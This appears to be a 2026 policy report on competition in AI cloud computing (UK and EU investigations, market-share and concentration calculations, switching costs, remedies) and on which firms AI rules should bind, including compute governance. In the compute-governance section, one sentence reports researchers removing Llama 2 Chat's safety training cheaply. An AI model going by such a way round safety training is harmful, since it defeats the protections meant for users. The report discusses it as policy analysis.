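The published version also omits confidential terms, and the views in it are those of the staff. Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chairman three days after publication, had filed a partly dissenting statement, which commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined. The law firm Troutman, in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), wrote that the study's significance was uncertain under the new administration. The study remains the best official account of how the early contracts worked, but all those partnerships have since changed.

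### Why the merger reviews stopped early

Regulators in the UK and the EU examined some of the same partnerships as possible mergers. Merger law applies only if the investor gains enough influence over the other company. The UK test is "material influence", which can fall well short of control, while the European Commission can review a deal only if it brings a lasting change of control.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ended all three reviews before reaching the question of harm:

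- **Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024.** Anthropic's UK sales were below the £70 million threshold then in force, and the two companies' combined share of any relevant UK market was too small to qualify instead.
- **Google and Anthropic, November 2024.** The CMA did not find that Google had gained material influence.
- **Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025.** The CMA found that Microsoft had had material influence since 2019 but had not moved from there to control. It took into account that OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for compute.

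Joel Bamford, who ran mergers at the CMA, wrote that the Microsoft decision did not mean the partnership was free of competition concerns. The European Commission had taken a similar position in 2024. It concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, but then asked the companies about their exclusivity clauses under ordinary competition law, which applies to agreements regardless of who controls the parties.

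These decisions settled only whether merger law applied, although they are often cited as clearances. The result for Amazon might differ today because Anthropic's UK sales have almost certainly passed the threshold, which is now £100 million. A regulator would still have to find that Amazon has material influence over Anthropic, even though its stake carries no votes or board seat. The regulator could base that finding on Anthropic's dependence on AWS for compute instead, but Anthropic's contracts with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX weaken that argument.

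### Did the partnerships shut out competitors?

Foreclosure means using control over something that rivals need, such as a supply or a group of customers, to keep them out of a market. A cloud provider that partners with a model developer could try this by keeping the developer's popular model off other clouds, or by denying compute to the developer's competitors.

Later events count against the strongest version of both claims. OpenAI now buys compute from Amazon, Microsoft's largest cloud competitor, and sells its models through Amazon too. Microsoft supplies and has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and Amazon has invested in both developers. If Microsoft intended to keep OpenAI's models on Azure permanently or to deprive Anthropic of compute, it did not succeed.

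That is weaker evidence about the years when exclusivity was in force. Bloomberg notes that the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models helped Microsoft's cloud sales early in the AI boom. Companies that moved to Azure for those models may have stayed after the models became available elsewhere, because moving costs money. OpenAI also got out of exclusivity largely because it needed more compute than Microsoft could supply. A smaller developer with modest needs would not have had that leverage, and regulators' questions at the time may have made Microsoft more willing to compromise.

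The large commitments that replaced exclusivity can also keep smaller clouds out. Anthropic's minimum commitments average $11 billion a year for AWS and about $17 billion for Google, or about $28 billion in total. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's total compute spending was running at about $18 billion a year. If its needs stopped growing, the two minimums would absorb all its demand, and a smaller cloud would be in the same position as the one that offered to do $1 billion of work for $700 million.

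In 2026 Anthropic's needs were growing too fast for that. Muppidi and Huang report that it signed dozens of contracts, including with data-centre start-ups and former cryptocurrency miners. The three big clouds account for only about 31% of its $895.4 billion in total commitments. Smaller suppliers are therefore getting business from at least one leading developer, though most of it came during a severe shortage. The minimums will matter more when compute is plentiful, and the AWS minimum runs until 2036.

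## Testing for market power and choosing a competition remedy

A contract that commits a customer's spending to one cloud provider does little harm if rival clouds can find plenty of other customers. Competition authorities therefore ask whether the provider has market power, the ability to keep prices high or quality low for a long time without losing so much business that it becomes unprofitable. They usually define the market, measure each company's share, examine how easily customers can switch, look for links to neighbouring markets and then choose a remedy.

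### Defining the market

In competition law, a market consists of products that customers would accept as substitutes for one another. Authorities often define a market by imagining that one company controls every supplier of a product and raises the price by 5%. If so many customers would leave that the increase would be unprofitable, the authorities add the product those customers would switch to and repeat the test.

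Suppose the imaginary company rents out accelerators at $4 an hour and saves $1 for every hour it doesn't sell. It earns $3 an hour, or $300 on 100 hours. If it raises the price to $4.20, it earns $3.20 an hour, so it earns more than before if it still sells 94 hours. The increase is profitable unless the company loses more than about 6% of its sales.

Accelerator rental looks like a market of its own. Rents for Nvidia's H200 and B200 more than doubled in 2026 and customers kept renewing, so few of them seem to have had a good substitute. Ordinary processors are far too slow to train a large model. The largest developers can buy their own chips, but that doesn't help a start-up that needs 64 of them for three weeks. The rise in rents is imperfect evidence because demand rose too, and the test for defining a market is about what happens when a supplier raises its price while demand stays the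 same.

Authorities have defined the market more broadly. The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025), from its investigation of cloud services, covers shared computing resources that customers use on demand, including processing, storage and networking. Synergy Research Group, the source of most published market shares, counts infrastructure as a service, platform as a service (ready-made components, such as databases, that the provider runs) and hosted private cloud (machines that the provider runs for a single customer).

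Defining the market broadly makes sense for a bank that rents storage, databases and processors together, but is less helpful for a customer who needs only accelerators. AI services made up about a third of the market Synergy measures in the third quarter of 2026, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), or roughly $56 billion of $168 billion. Even that third probably includes sales of model access as well as rented chips.

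### Market shares and the concentration index

The table shows Synergy's worldwide shares for three quarters. The latest come from Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*.

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 29% | 28% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 15% | 16% |
| Sum of the three | 62% | 63% | 61% |
| Whole market | $107 billion | $143 billion | $168 billion |

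CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gives the three companies a combined 67% of the market in the second quarter, but the individual shares in the same article add up to 63%. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) shows that the 67% covers only public cloud, where their share is larger, and excludes hosted private cloud. Their share of the full $143 billion market is 63%.

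Authorities often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of every company's squared percentage share. It runs from close to zero, for a market of many tiny companies, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. One company with 40% adds 1,600 points, while four companies with 10% each add 400 in total.

The second-quarter shares of the three largest clouds add 28² + 20² + 15² = 784 + 400 + 225 = 1,409 to the index. The other providers hold the remaining 37%. If none of them has more than 4%, each adds at most four times its share, so together they add at most 4 × 37 = 148 and the index can't exceed 1,557.

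Haranas lists enough smaller companies to calculate the third-quarter index more precisely. The top three contribute 1,293 points. Alibaba and Oracle have 4% each, SpaceX has 3%, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce have 2% each. With another dozen companies at around 1% each, the index comes to about 1,360.

Both results are below 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. Limiting the market to public cloud probably wouldn't change that. If the three companies split their 67% in the same proportions as their 63%, they contribute about 1,594 points, and the total stays under 1,800 as long as no other provider has more than about 6%.

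Concentration has also fallen since 2025. The three companies' combined share rose from 61% in the third quarter of 2023 to 62% in the same quarter of 2024 and 63% in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). A year later it was back at around 61%. (Synergy's 63% for 2025 is a point above the sum in the table because of rounding.) SpaceX, which began selling cloud services in 2026, already has 3% of the world market, or about $5 billion a quarter.

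#### A narrower region

US agencies use the 1,800 threshold to decide which mergers to treat as suspect, not to test whether an existing company has market power. Also, few customers may be able to choose among all the providers counted in a worldwide figure. A British hospital may have to keep its data in the UK, and a European bank may want a provider with data centres nearby and staff who know its regulator.

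AWS and Microsoft each have up to 40% of customer spending in the UK, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Google had 5% to 10% in the CMA's 2025 findings, as TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft* reports. Two companies with 30% each would contribute 1,800 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and two with 35% each would contribute 2,450.

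Europe as a whole is close to the threshold. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*, citing European Commission data, gives AWS a 30% market share and Azure 25%, which together contribute 1,525 points. If Google had 14%, as it did worldwide in early 2026, the total would be 1,721. The companies sharing the other 31% could raise it to as much as 1,845 if none of them exceeded 4%.

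#### Accelerators alone

Nobody publishes each provider's share of accelerator rental, but specialised clouds would certainly have larger shares of that market than of the cloud market as a whole. AI services make up about a third of the cloud market. If CoreWeave and SpaceX earned all their cloud revenue from AI services, CoreWeave's 2% of the whole market would be about 6% of the AI segment, and SpaceX's 3% would be about 9%. The concentration index could therefore be lower for accelerator rental than for cloud services generally.

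It could also understate market power, because the index relies on customers being able to turn to a rival when one supplier raises its price, and in a shortage rivals have no spare capacity. Suppose customers want 100,000 accelerators and providers have 105,000, of which the largest owns 20,000. The others can supply only 85,000, so some customers have to use the largest provider whatever it charges, even though its share is only 19%. Electricity regulators call such a company a pivotal supplier and test for it separately, because power stations, like clouds, can't add capacity quickly.

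The cloud market in 2026 resembles this example. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.3 million a year, and that customers used the capacity almost as fast as Amazon added it, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026). The rise in rents supports his account, though he had every reason to stress demand to investors.

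Sales figures also don't show who controls the chips. Synergy counts Anthropic and OpenAI as cloud providers because of their platform businesses, although both rent most of their compute from companies higher on the same list. It is therefore wrong to treat Anthropic as a fully independent source of compute. Adding its 2% share to AWS's 26% would raise the third-quarter index by 104 points, but that would go too far because Anthropic also rents from Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

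### What keeps customers from switching

Fewer than 1% of UK customers switch cloud providers each year, according to TechRadar's report on the CMA's 2025 findings. This rate alone doesn't prove lock-in (a situation in which leaving costs so much that a customer stays with a worse or more expensive provider), because satisfied customers also stay, and customers told the CMA that they valued AWS's and Microsoft's products. The CMA's case therefore depends on the specific obstacles to switching that it found.

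#### Egress fees

Suppose the start-up that needed 64 GPUs for a three-week training run keeps 200 terabytes of data at a hyperscaler, which charges an egress fee of 5 cents a gigabyte. At the median on-demand prices for an H100, the run costs about $254,500 at a hyperscaler and $134,500 at a specialised cloud. Moving the data would cost $10,000, while the run would be $120,000 cheaper, so the fee wouldn't stop a sensible customer from leaving.

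The fee matters more to a customer that wants to use two clouds at once. If the start-up leaves its data at the hyperscaler and sends 200 terabytes to another cloud every month, it pays $120,000 a year, which would cancel the saving on the training run. Egress fees therefore discourage customers from moving data regularly between clouds more than from switching provider once, except for customers with very large archives.

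#### Proprietary services

Software that relies on one provider's database or tools may need rewriting before it can run elsewhere. Even a company that avoids such tools has to recreate its identity and access management, the rules that determine which people and programs can open which data, because clouds organise these rules differently. Many companies use Kubernetes, an open-source system for running packaged software across many machines, to make their applications portable, but the clouds add their own features to it.

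A developer that chooses a cheaper custom accelerator may also find it harder to leave its cloud provider later. Engineers who have spent months tuning a model for Trainium can't move that work to an Nvidia GPU without changes.

#### Licensing

The CMA found that Microsoft charges AWS and Google much higher wholesale prices for some of its business software than it charges its own Azure customers. Suppose a machine rents for $100 a month on either cloud, and the Microsoft software on it costs $40 on Azure and $70 on AWS. AWS would have to cut the machine's rent by $30 to match Azure's total, so it could lose the customer even if it runs machines just as efficiently.

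#### Committed-spend discounts

The discount on a committed spend can apply to everything the customer buys from that provider. Suppose a company uses services with a list price of $10 million a year and gets 15% off if it buys all of them from one cloud, so it pays $8.5 million. If it moved services that list for $2 million to a smaller cloud, it would lose the discount and pay $8 million for the rest. The smaller cloud would have to charge less than $500,000, more than 75% below list price, to save the company any money.

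According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the CMA identified committed-spend agreements and volume discounts among the causes of lock-in. But the CMA's investigation proposed action only on egress fees, interoperability (how well different providers' systems work together) and Microsoft's licensing. None of the steps that followed deals with committed spend.

### Links to neighbouring markets

A company can use its strength in one market to win customers in another. The best evidence of this concerns Microsoft's business software, where the CMA could compare the prices Microsoft charged for the same product on different clouds. More than a million UK organisations use this software, with around 20 million monthly users, so many organisations have to consider licence costs when they choose a cloud.

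AI could strengthen the link. Microsoft's Copilot assistant already has more than twice as many UK business customers as any alternative, according to *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026), an analysis of the CMA's latest proposals by the law firm Macfarlanes. Microsoft argues that Copilot is a separate layer of AI products and doesn't belong with its older office software, but the CMA has provisionally rejected this argument.

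Regulators also worry that partnerships with model developers bring customers to the largest clouds. FTC staff raised this concern in their study of these deals. The European Commission provisionally considers that AI tools and partnerships have become decisive when companies choose a cloud, and that AWS and Azure keep much of the new demand within their own services.

The CMA's investigation expected AI to reinforce existing positions, but the worldwide shares offer limited support for this. In the year to September 2026, AWS lost three points of market share and Microsoft lost one, while Google gained three. AWS's revenue still grew by 39% and Azure's by 48%, so both captured much of the new demand, but less than in proportion to their earlier shares. Europe may differ, since SpaceX's sales come largely from a few American developers.

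### The UK's voluntary approach

The CMA began its cloud investigation in October 2023 and published its final decision on 31 July 2025. It concluded that competition was not working well and that AWS and Microsoft had significant market power. According to the *Cloud services market investigation* page, the main recommendation was that the CMA should prioritise investigating whether both companies' cloud businesses should have strategic market status (SMS).

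Strategic market status (SMS) is a designation under the UK's digital markets law for a company with substantial and entrenched market power in a particular digital activity. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can designate a company that has done nothing wrong, and can then impose binding rules on its conduct, such as how it prices a product for rivals.

In March 2026 the CMA's board chose to seek voluntary changes instead. Its chair, Doug Gurr, who once ran Amazon's UK business, took no part in the decision. AWS and Microsoft agreed to several steps:

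- They stop charging egress fees to customers who are switching provider. The exemption lasts at least 180 days and starts when a customer decides to move even one service.
- They lower egress fees for customers who use several clouds.
- They connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's, and will consider links to other clouds.
- They give customers and competitors a clear way to request technical information and features that would help systems work together.

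The first step is only partly new. In March 2024, Microsoft had already announced free egress for customers leaving Azure, according to *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*, part of the CMA's investigation. The 2026 improvement is mostly in the terms, because a customer can now move one service without leaving the provider altogether and has six months to do it.

The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword* quotes opposing views of the decision. Kip Meek, who had chaired the investigation, called it sensible and pragmatic, and said voluntary changes reduced the risk of a remedy having unintended consequences. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, warned that voluntary commitments from large technology companies are hard to enforce. The CMA can still open a formal SMS investigation if progress stalls, which gives both companies a reason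 to cooperate. But an investigation and any resulting rules would take many months, during which customers would keep their existing contracts.

The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, so in May it opened an SMS investigation into Microsoft's business software. On 16 October it proposed to designate the company. The proposal covers PC and server operating systems, office software, databases and security software. Microsoft objects that these products have different purposes, customers and competitors. Macfarlanes reports that the CMA would treat cloud services as an adjacent activity, which would let it act on licensing without designating Azure. The CMA is considering a rule that Microsoft must offer its software on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms whichever cloud the customer uses. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed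 decision* (2026).

On the same day in October, the CMA reported that AWS and Microsoft had removed transfer fees for customers changing provider, reduced them for customers using several clouds, and begun connecting their data centres with rivals, starting with Google. It said obstacles remained, and both companies agreed to work next on identity and access management and on making portable applications easier to move. In November the CMA asked developers for evidence on both subjects (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026), and it plans another update in spring 2027.

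The update lists what the companies have changed but doesn't show that customers have benefited. A better test would be whether more than 1% of customers now switch providers each year, more of them use two cloud providers, and the prices they pay have fallen. Six months was probably too short for much of this to show.

### The EU's gatekeeper case

The European Union has taken a more formal route under its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes obligations on gatekeepers, meaning large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. On 18 November 2025, the European Commission announced three investigations, two into whether AWS and Azure should be gatekeepers and one into whether the DMA's existing obligations work for cloud computing (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025).

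The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The user thresholds fit online shops and social networks better than cloud services, because millions of people may use a bank's app that runs on AWS without opening an AWS account.

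A service below the thresholds can still qualify if the Commission investigates and finds that the company has a significant impact on the EU market, that the service is an important gateway between businesses and end users, and that the company's position is entrenched and durable. The Commission can consider the company's size, its number of users, the cost of switching and its links to other businesses.

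On 25 June 2026 the European Commission provisionally concluded that AWS and Azure met these conditions, and *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) gives its reasons. Amazon and Microsoft are already gatekeepers for other services, which counts as evidence of their impact. Their cloud services have large turnover, long-standing leading positions and customers who face high switching costs, and their investment seems to have far outpaced that of competitors.

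The Commission had not published its final decision by early December. On 30 November, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that the Commission was set to designate both services within weeks, though the timing could change. If it decides before the end of December, both companies will have to comply by the end of June 2027. Fines can reach 10% of global annual turnover.

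Designation would limit self-preferencing (favouring one's own products over those of rivals) and impose duties on interoperability and data portability. AWS and Azure would also face new conditions, which CNA's sources declined to describe. One existing rule would be directly relevant to the deals with model developers, because it bars a gatekeeper from using private data that businesses generate on its service to compete with them. Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that its cloud partners can see its prices and commercial terms. The Commission or a court would have to decide how far the rule covers information that Amazon obtains through a contract rather than through Anthropic's use of AWS.

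#### The companies' objections

Amazon argues that Europe's cloud market is already competitive and that the DMA would overlap with other laws. It also says the extra burden could hurt Europe's competitiveness, according to Maruccia in *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*. Amazon is partly right about the overlap, because the EU's Data Act already regulates switching for every cloud provider. But the Data Act has no equivalent to the DMA's ban on gatekeepers using customers' data to compete with them.

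Microsoft complains that the Commission has ignored Google's growing power, which is a reasonable objection worldwide. Google Cloud's revenue grew by 103% in the year to September, and if market shares keep shifting at that year's pace, Google will pass Microsoft in 2027. However, that revenue growth includes sales of TPU systems to other data-centre operators, which aren't cloud rentals. Google was also far weaker than Microsoft in the UK when the CMA measured their positions. Google's growth is a reason to keep the company under review, but it doesn't show that Azure's existing customers can leave cheaply.

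### The Data Act and the United States

The Data Act applies to cloud providers of every size that serve EU customers. Since January 2024, providers have been able to charge departing customers no more than the switch costs the provider. From 12 January 2027, they can't charge any switching fees, including egress fees for moving the customer's data out.

The ban has two gaps. A customer that uses two clouds at the same time may still have to pay egress fees, though these can't exceed the provider's costs. The law's definition of switching charges also excludes penalties for ending a contract early, so a company with two years left on a spending commitment can move its data out for free but still owe the rest of the committed amount.

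The United States has no comparable law for gatekeepers. Press reports in late 2024 described a broad FTC investigation of Microsoft that included cloud computing and software licensing. Such an investigation is largely confidential, and the FTC would have to win a case or reach a settlement before Microsoft had to change anything. US courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half of a market, so a case based on AWS's overall share would be difficult. A case against Microsoft's licensing is more promising because Microsoft's share of office software is much larger.

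### Which remedies would help someone who needs accelerators

Most of these measures make it easier to move data and software, and they do less for a customer who can't find any chips to rent.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Moving data and software | Access to scarce accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| No egress fee when switching | Voluntary in the UK; EU law from January 2027 | Removes one cost of leaving | Helps only if another cloud has chips available |
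| Lower fees and direct links between clouds | Voluntary in the UK, under way | Makes it cheaper to use two clouds | Customers can rent chips away from their data; the first links join only the three largest clouds |
| Equal licence terms for Microsoft software | Under consideration in the UK | Removes a price penalty on other clouds | Very little, since AI training mostly runs on Linux |
| Gatekeeper designation | Expected in the EU | Adds portability and interoperability duties | No existing duty to supply chips |
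| Limits on committed spend and volume discounts | Not among the published proposals | Lets customers move part of their work | Could help smaller clouds win customers, but adds no chips at first |
| Duty to share accelerators fairly | Not among the published proposals | None | Changes who gets chips first |

Direct links between clouds are the most useful of the current measures for AI, because a company could keep its data at AWS and train its models wherever chips are available or cheaper. Specialised clouds offer the largest saving, but AWS and Microsoft have started by connecting to each other and Google. The CMA could help buyers of compute more by pressing for a link to CoreWeave or Nebius than by securing another cut in egress fees.

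The DMA's requirement to give businesses access on fair and non-discriminatory terms covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. Its ban on self-preferencing concerns how a gatekeeper ranks and displays products, so it might stop AWS from listing its own model, Ergo, above Claude in Bedrock's catalogue, but it probably wouldn't stop AWS from reserving its newest chips for Ergo. The Commission's third investigation could lead to obligations that fit cloud computing better, and the undisclosed conditions for AWS and Azure might also go further.

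A duty to share accelerators would address the problem directly, but it has serious drawbacks. If customers want 130,000 accelerators and a provider has 100,000, no rule can fill every order. Filling 77% of each order might be useless to a developer whose training run needs all its chips at once. A regulator would have to decide whose work matters most, and providers that had to share new capacity might build less of it. A narrower rule could work better. It could, for example, require a cloud provider that also sells its own models to offer outside developers the same waiting times and prices as its own model team. The regulator would need the provider's internal records to check compliance, because outsiders can't see how a provider assigns its chips.

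The shortage also starts further up the supply chain, with Nvidia and its suppliers. Neither the UK nor the EU cloud case covers them, so even a fully effective remedy against AWS and Microsoft would leave the number of new chips unchanged.

Making it easier to switch clouds is still worthwhile, because it becomes more useful as supply recovers and more clouds have chips to offer. Long spending commitments would then become the bigger obstacle to switching, and the UK and EU have so far done little about them.

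## Deciding which company a rule should bind

Competition authorities single out cloud providers because of their market power, but lawmakers who want to prevent harm from AI have a wider choice. For example, they could require the chip maker, the cloud provider, the model developer or the application developer to test a powerful model before the public can use it. The best choice depends on which company can spot a problem and act on it, how easily a regulator can reach each company, and how much damage its mistakes would do.

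| | Chip maker | Cloud provider | Model developer | Application developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many there are | A handful | Three very large ones and dozens of smaller ones | Tens at the frontier, many more that adapt models | Thousands |
| What it knows about the use | Who bought the chips, sometimes where they went | Customer, chips, hours and traffic; content only on a managed model service | What the model can do; how people use it on the developer's own service | The purpose and the users |
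| What it can stop | Future sales | A customer's account | A release, or access to its own service | Its own product |
| Where the law can reach it | Mostly the United States | Its headquarters and wherever it has data centres | Where it is based or sells; hard if it only publishes weights | Where it does business |
| What a mistake costs | Many buyers wait months for chips | A customer can lose all its systems at once | Every product built on the model suffers | Usually one product |

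Each column represents a role, and a company such as Amazon may fill several, so lawmakers need to specify which of its activities a rule covers.

### Comparing the four

A regulator can easily keep track of Nvidia and its few competitors. Cloud providers are harder to count, because specialised clouds keep opening alongside the three largest. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of organisations developing frontier models in the tens.

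Application developers are far more numerous. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 large model providers and traced business relationships through more than 13,000 public documents. It found about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 without those that appear only once or twice. The total includes investors, universities and public bodies. But the data omit private deals and are most complete around the large model providers, so many small application developers are probably missing.

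Application developers know the most about how people will use a product, but they may know little about the model's faults. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same problem for users, who may be unaware of limitations that someone further up the chain has already found. The model developer has the test results and can see how people use the model on its own service, but not when a customer runs a downloaded copy. The chip maker usually knows, at most, where the racks were sent.

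A cloud provider can often tell that a customer is training something large, but not whether the resulting model will be used to read X-rays or write malware. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) explains that accelerators answering users' requests need constant internet traffic, while training usually draws on data stored nearby.

A company that knows about a problem may not be able to stop it. A chip maker can refuse new orders, but it normally can't switch off chips it has already sold. A cloud provider can close an account within minutes, but stopping one particular model is harder. *Governing Through the Cloud* concluded in 2024 that a provider couldn't do this unless it could see the customer's code or data. A model developer can withhold a model or block a user of its own service, but it can't recall weights (the numbers that make up a trained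 model) once people have downloaded them. An application developer can withdraw its product, but customers may buy a similar one.

Most chip makers and large cloud providers have their headquarters in the United States, so American law applies to them. Other governments can regulate a cloud provider through the data centres on their territory, which the provider can't move. Model developers can work from almost anywhere, so the EU's AI Act covers any developer that puts a model on the EU market. This works well for a company that would lose European customers if it didn't comply, but badly for an anonymous group that posts weights online. An application developer is normally subject to the courts where it sells, but a regulator may have to pursue hundreds of small companies one at a time.

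Mistakes higher up the supply chain tend to hurt more people. If a government wrongly blocks a shipment of chips, every customer of the data centre that needs them waits longer. If a cloud provider wrongly closes a company's account, the company may lose its website and payroll as well as its AI tool. If a developer withdraws a model, every product built on it needs a replacement model.

Cloud providers would also make many mistakes if they had to search for rare offenders. Suppose 10,000 customers rent enough accelerators to need checking, and five of them are breaking the rules. A test that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 104 customers, about 100 of them innocent.

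These differences suggest that different rules should bind different companies. The model developer should test a model's general abilities, because it can do so once for everybody. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data, which can be done more reliably in the model itself than in each product built on it. The application developer should make sure that a product is safe for its particular users. A cloud provider is best placed to find customers who use very large amounts of compute and to cut off a customer when the law requires it. Rules for chip makers should mostly be limited to who can buy hardware.

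### The case for regulating through compute

Compute governance means using chips, or information about chips, to make and enforce rules about AI. Sastry and colleagues argue that this is easier than controlling the data, algorithms or skilled people that AI also needs. Compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, which fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, meaning that a supplier can withhold it. Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold because people can copy them. Compute is also countable, because a regulator can add up chips and calculate how much work they can do.

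The fourth reason is that few companies supply it. TSMC makes most advanced accelerators, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A rule that binds one of these companies affects almost everyone who wants the newest chips.

Such rules can also leave ordinary computing alone. Sastry and colleagues estimated that data-centre accelerators made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Their share has surely grown since, but a rule about large clusters of accelerators still wouldn't affect laptops and phones.

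The paper gives two reasons why regulating only harmful uses of AI, as governments do with most products, wouldn't be enough for the most dangerous models. First, running a copy of a model takes far less compute than training the original, so a regulator could never find every copy, especially after a theft. Second, some harms spread well beyond the place where somebody uses the model. If a model helps design a new virus, shutting that model down afterwards doesn't remove the virus. Regulators would therefore need to know about such a model while its developer was still training it.

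This argument is convincing for models that are expensive to train, but compute is a poor guide to some other risks. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed people with less than a hundredth of the training compute of GPT-4. A specialised model for designing pathogens might need similarly little compute. Changing a finished model can also cost almost nothing. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

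Developers can also make a model more capable after training, for example by letting it work on a problem for longer or connecting it to other software. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the former US executive order count only the compute used in training. A developer could train a model below the threshold and make it more capable when people use it.

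Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The newest models may still need huge clusters, which would let regulators keep identifying their developers. But a company with a few hundred chips may be able to reproduce the abilities that worried regulators two years earlier. Compute governance is therefore most useful for gaining time before a dangerous ability can be reached with little compute.

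### Four roles for cloud providers

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim and seven co-authors proposed four roles for companies that supply large amounts of compute. The table shows what they considered feasible in 2024 and how far lawmakers have gone since.

| Role | What the provider would do | Feasible in 2024? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing systems | Protect models and data from theft | Against opportunists, yes; against expert, well-funded attackers, no | EU law puts the security of the most powerful models on their developers |
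| Keeping records | Record who used how much compute | Yes, providers already did much of this for billing | The US order that built on these records is no longer in force |
| Verifying customers | Check who customers are, and the type and size of their largest jobs | Probably, but not details such as the training data | No such duty in the AI laws discussed below |
| Enforcing rules | Limit or cut off a customer's compute | Yes for an account, no for a single model | Providers enforce their own terms; a California bill that went further failed |

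The US executive order of October 2023 came closest to adopting the proposal. It required developers to report very large training runs, owners to report very large clusters, and cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required operators of large clusters to identify certain customers and be able to promptly shut down those customers' computing resources. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the narrower law he signed a year later omits those duties.

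The proposal concentrates on customers who rent raw computing power and leaves out services that sell access to ready-made models, even though a cloud provider can see the most through those services. AWS's review of how some customers use Claude on Bedrock resembles the verifying role, but it is based on a contract with Anthropic that the two companies can change when they like, as they did in 2026.

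### Whom current laws bind

According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the EU's AI Act divides its duties among three main groups: providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers, which use those systems. Compute providers aren't one of these groups. Under the definition reprinted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), a provider is a company that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

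Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. A developer that rents its hardware has to secure that hardware's protection through its contract with the cloud provider.

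What the Act requires of a cloud depends on what the cloud is selling:

- If it rents accelerators to a developer, it has no duties as a provider or deployer of the developer's model.
- If it resells Claude under Anthropic's name, Anthropic is still the model's provider.
- If it sells its own model, as AWS does with Ergo, it is the provider and has the same duties as any other developer.
- If it lists somebody else's high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool, it may count as a distributor. It will then have to check that the provider has completed the required paperwork, once the rules for high-risk systems apply.

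A cloud company whose service is part of a high-risk system may also have to agree in writing to give that system's provider information and technical help. This could matter for managed model services, though it is much weaker than a duty to monitor customers.

Responsibility can also move down the chain. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The original provider normally has to help the new one comply, but *Regulating AI Agents* notes an exception for original providers that clearly specified that nobody should turn their system into a high-risk one. By including this in its terms of use, an original provider could therefore leave an application developer with all of a provider's duties but little of the information needed to meet them.

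American frontier laws are narrower. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois frontier law also fall mainly on developers. Under California's definition, a cloud provider that trains its own model above the threshold is a developer, but one that only hosts or resells someone else's model is not.

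As of 2 December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The bill as introduced would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the bill would preserve state rules for deployers and users, and that a revision outlined in November would also let stricter state laws for developers stand. Neither version would clearly prevent a state from regulating cloud providers.

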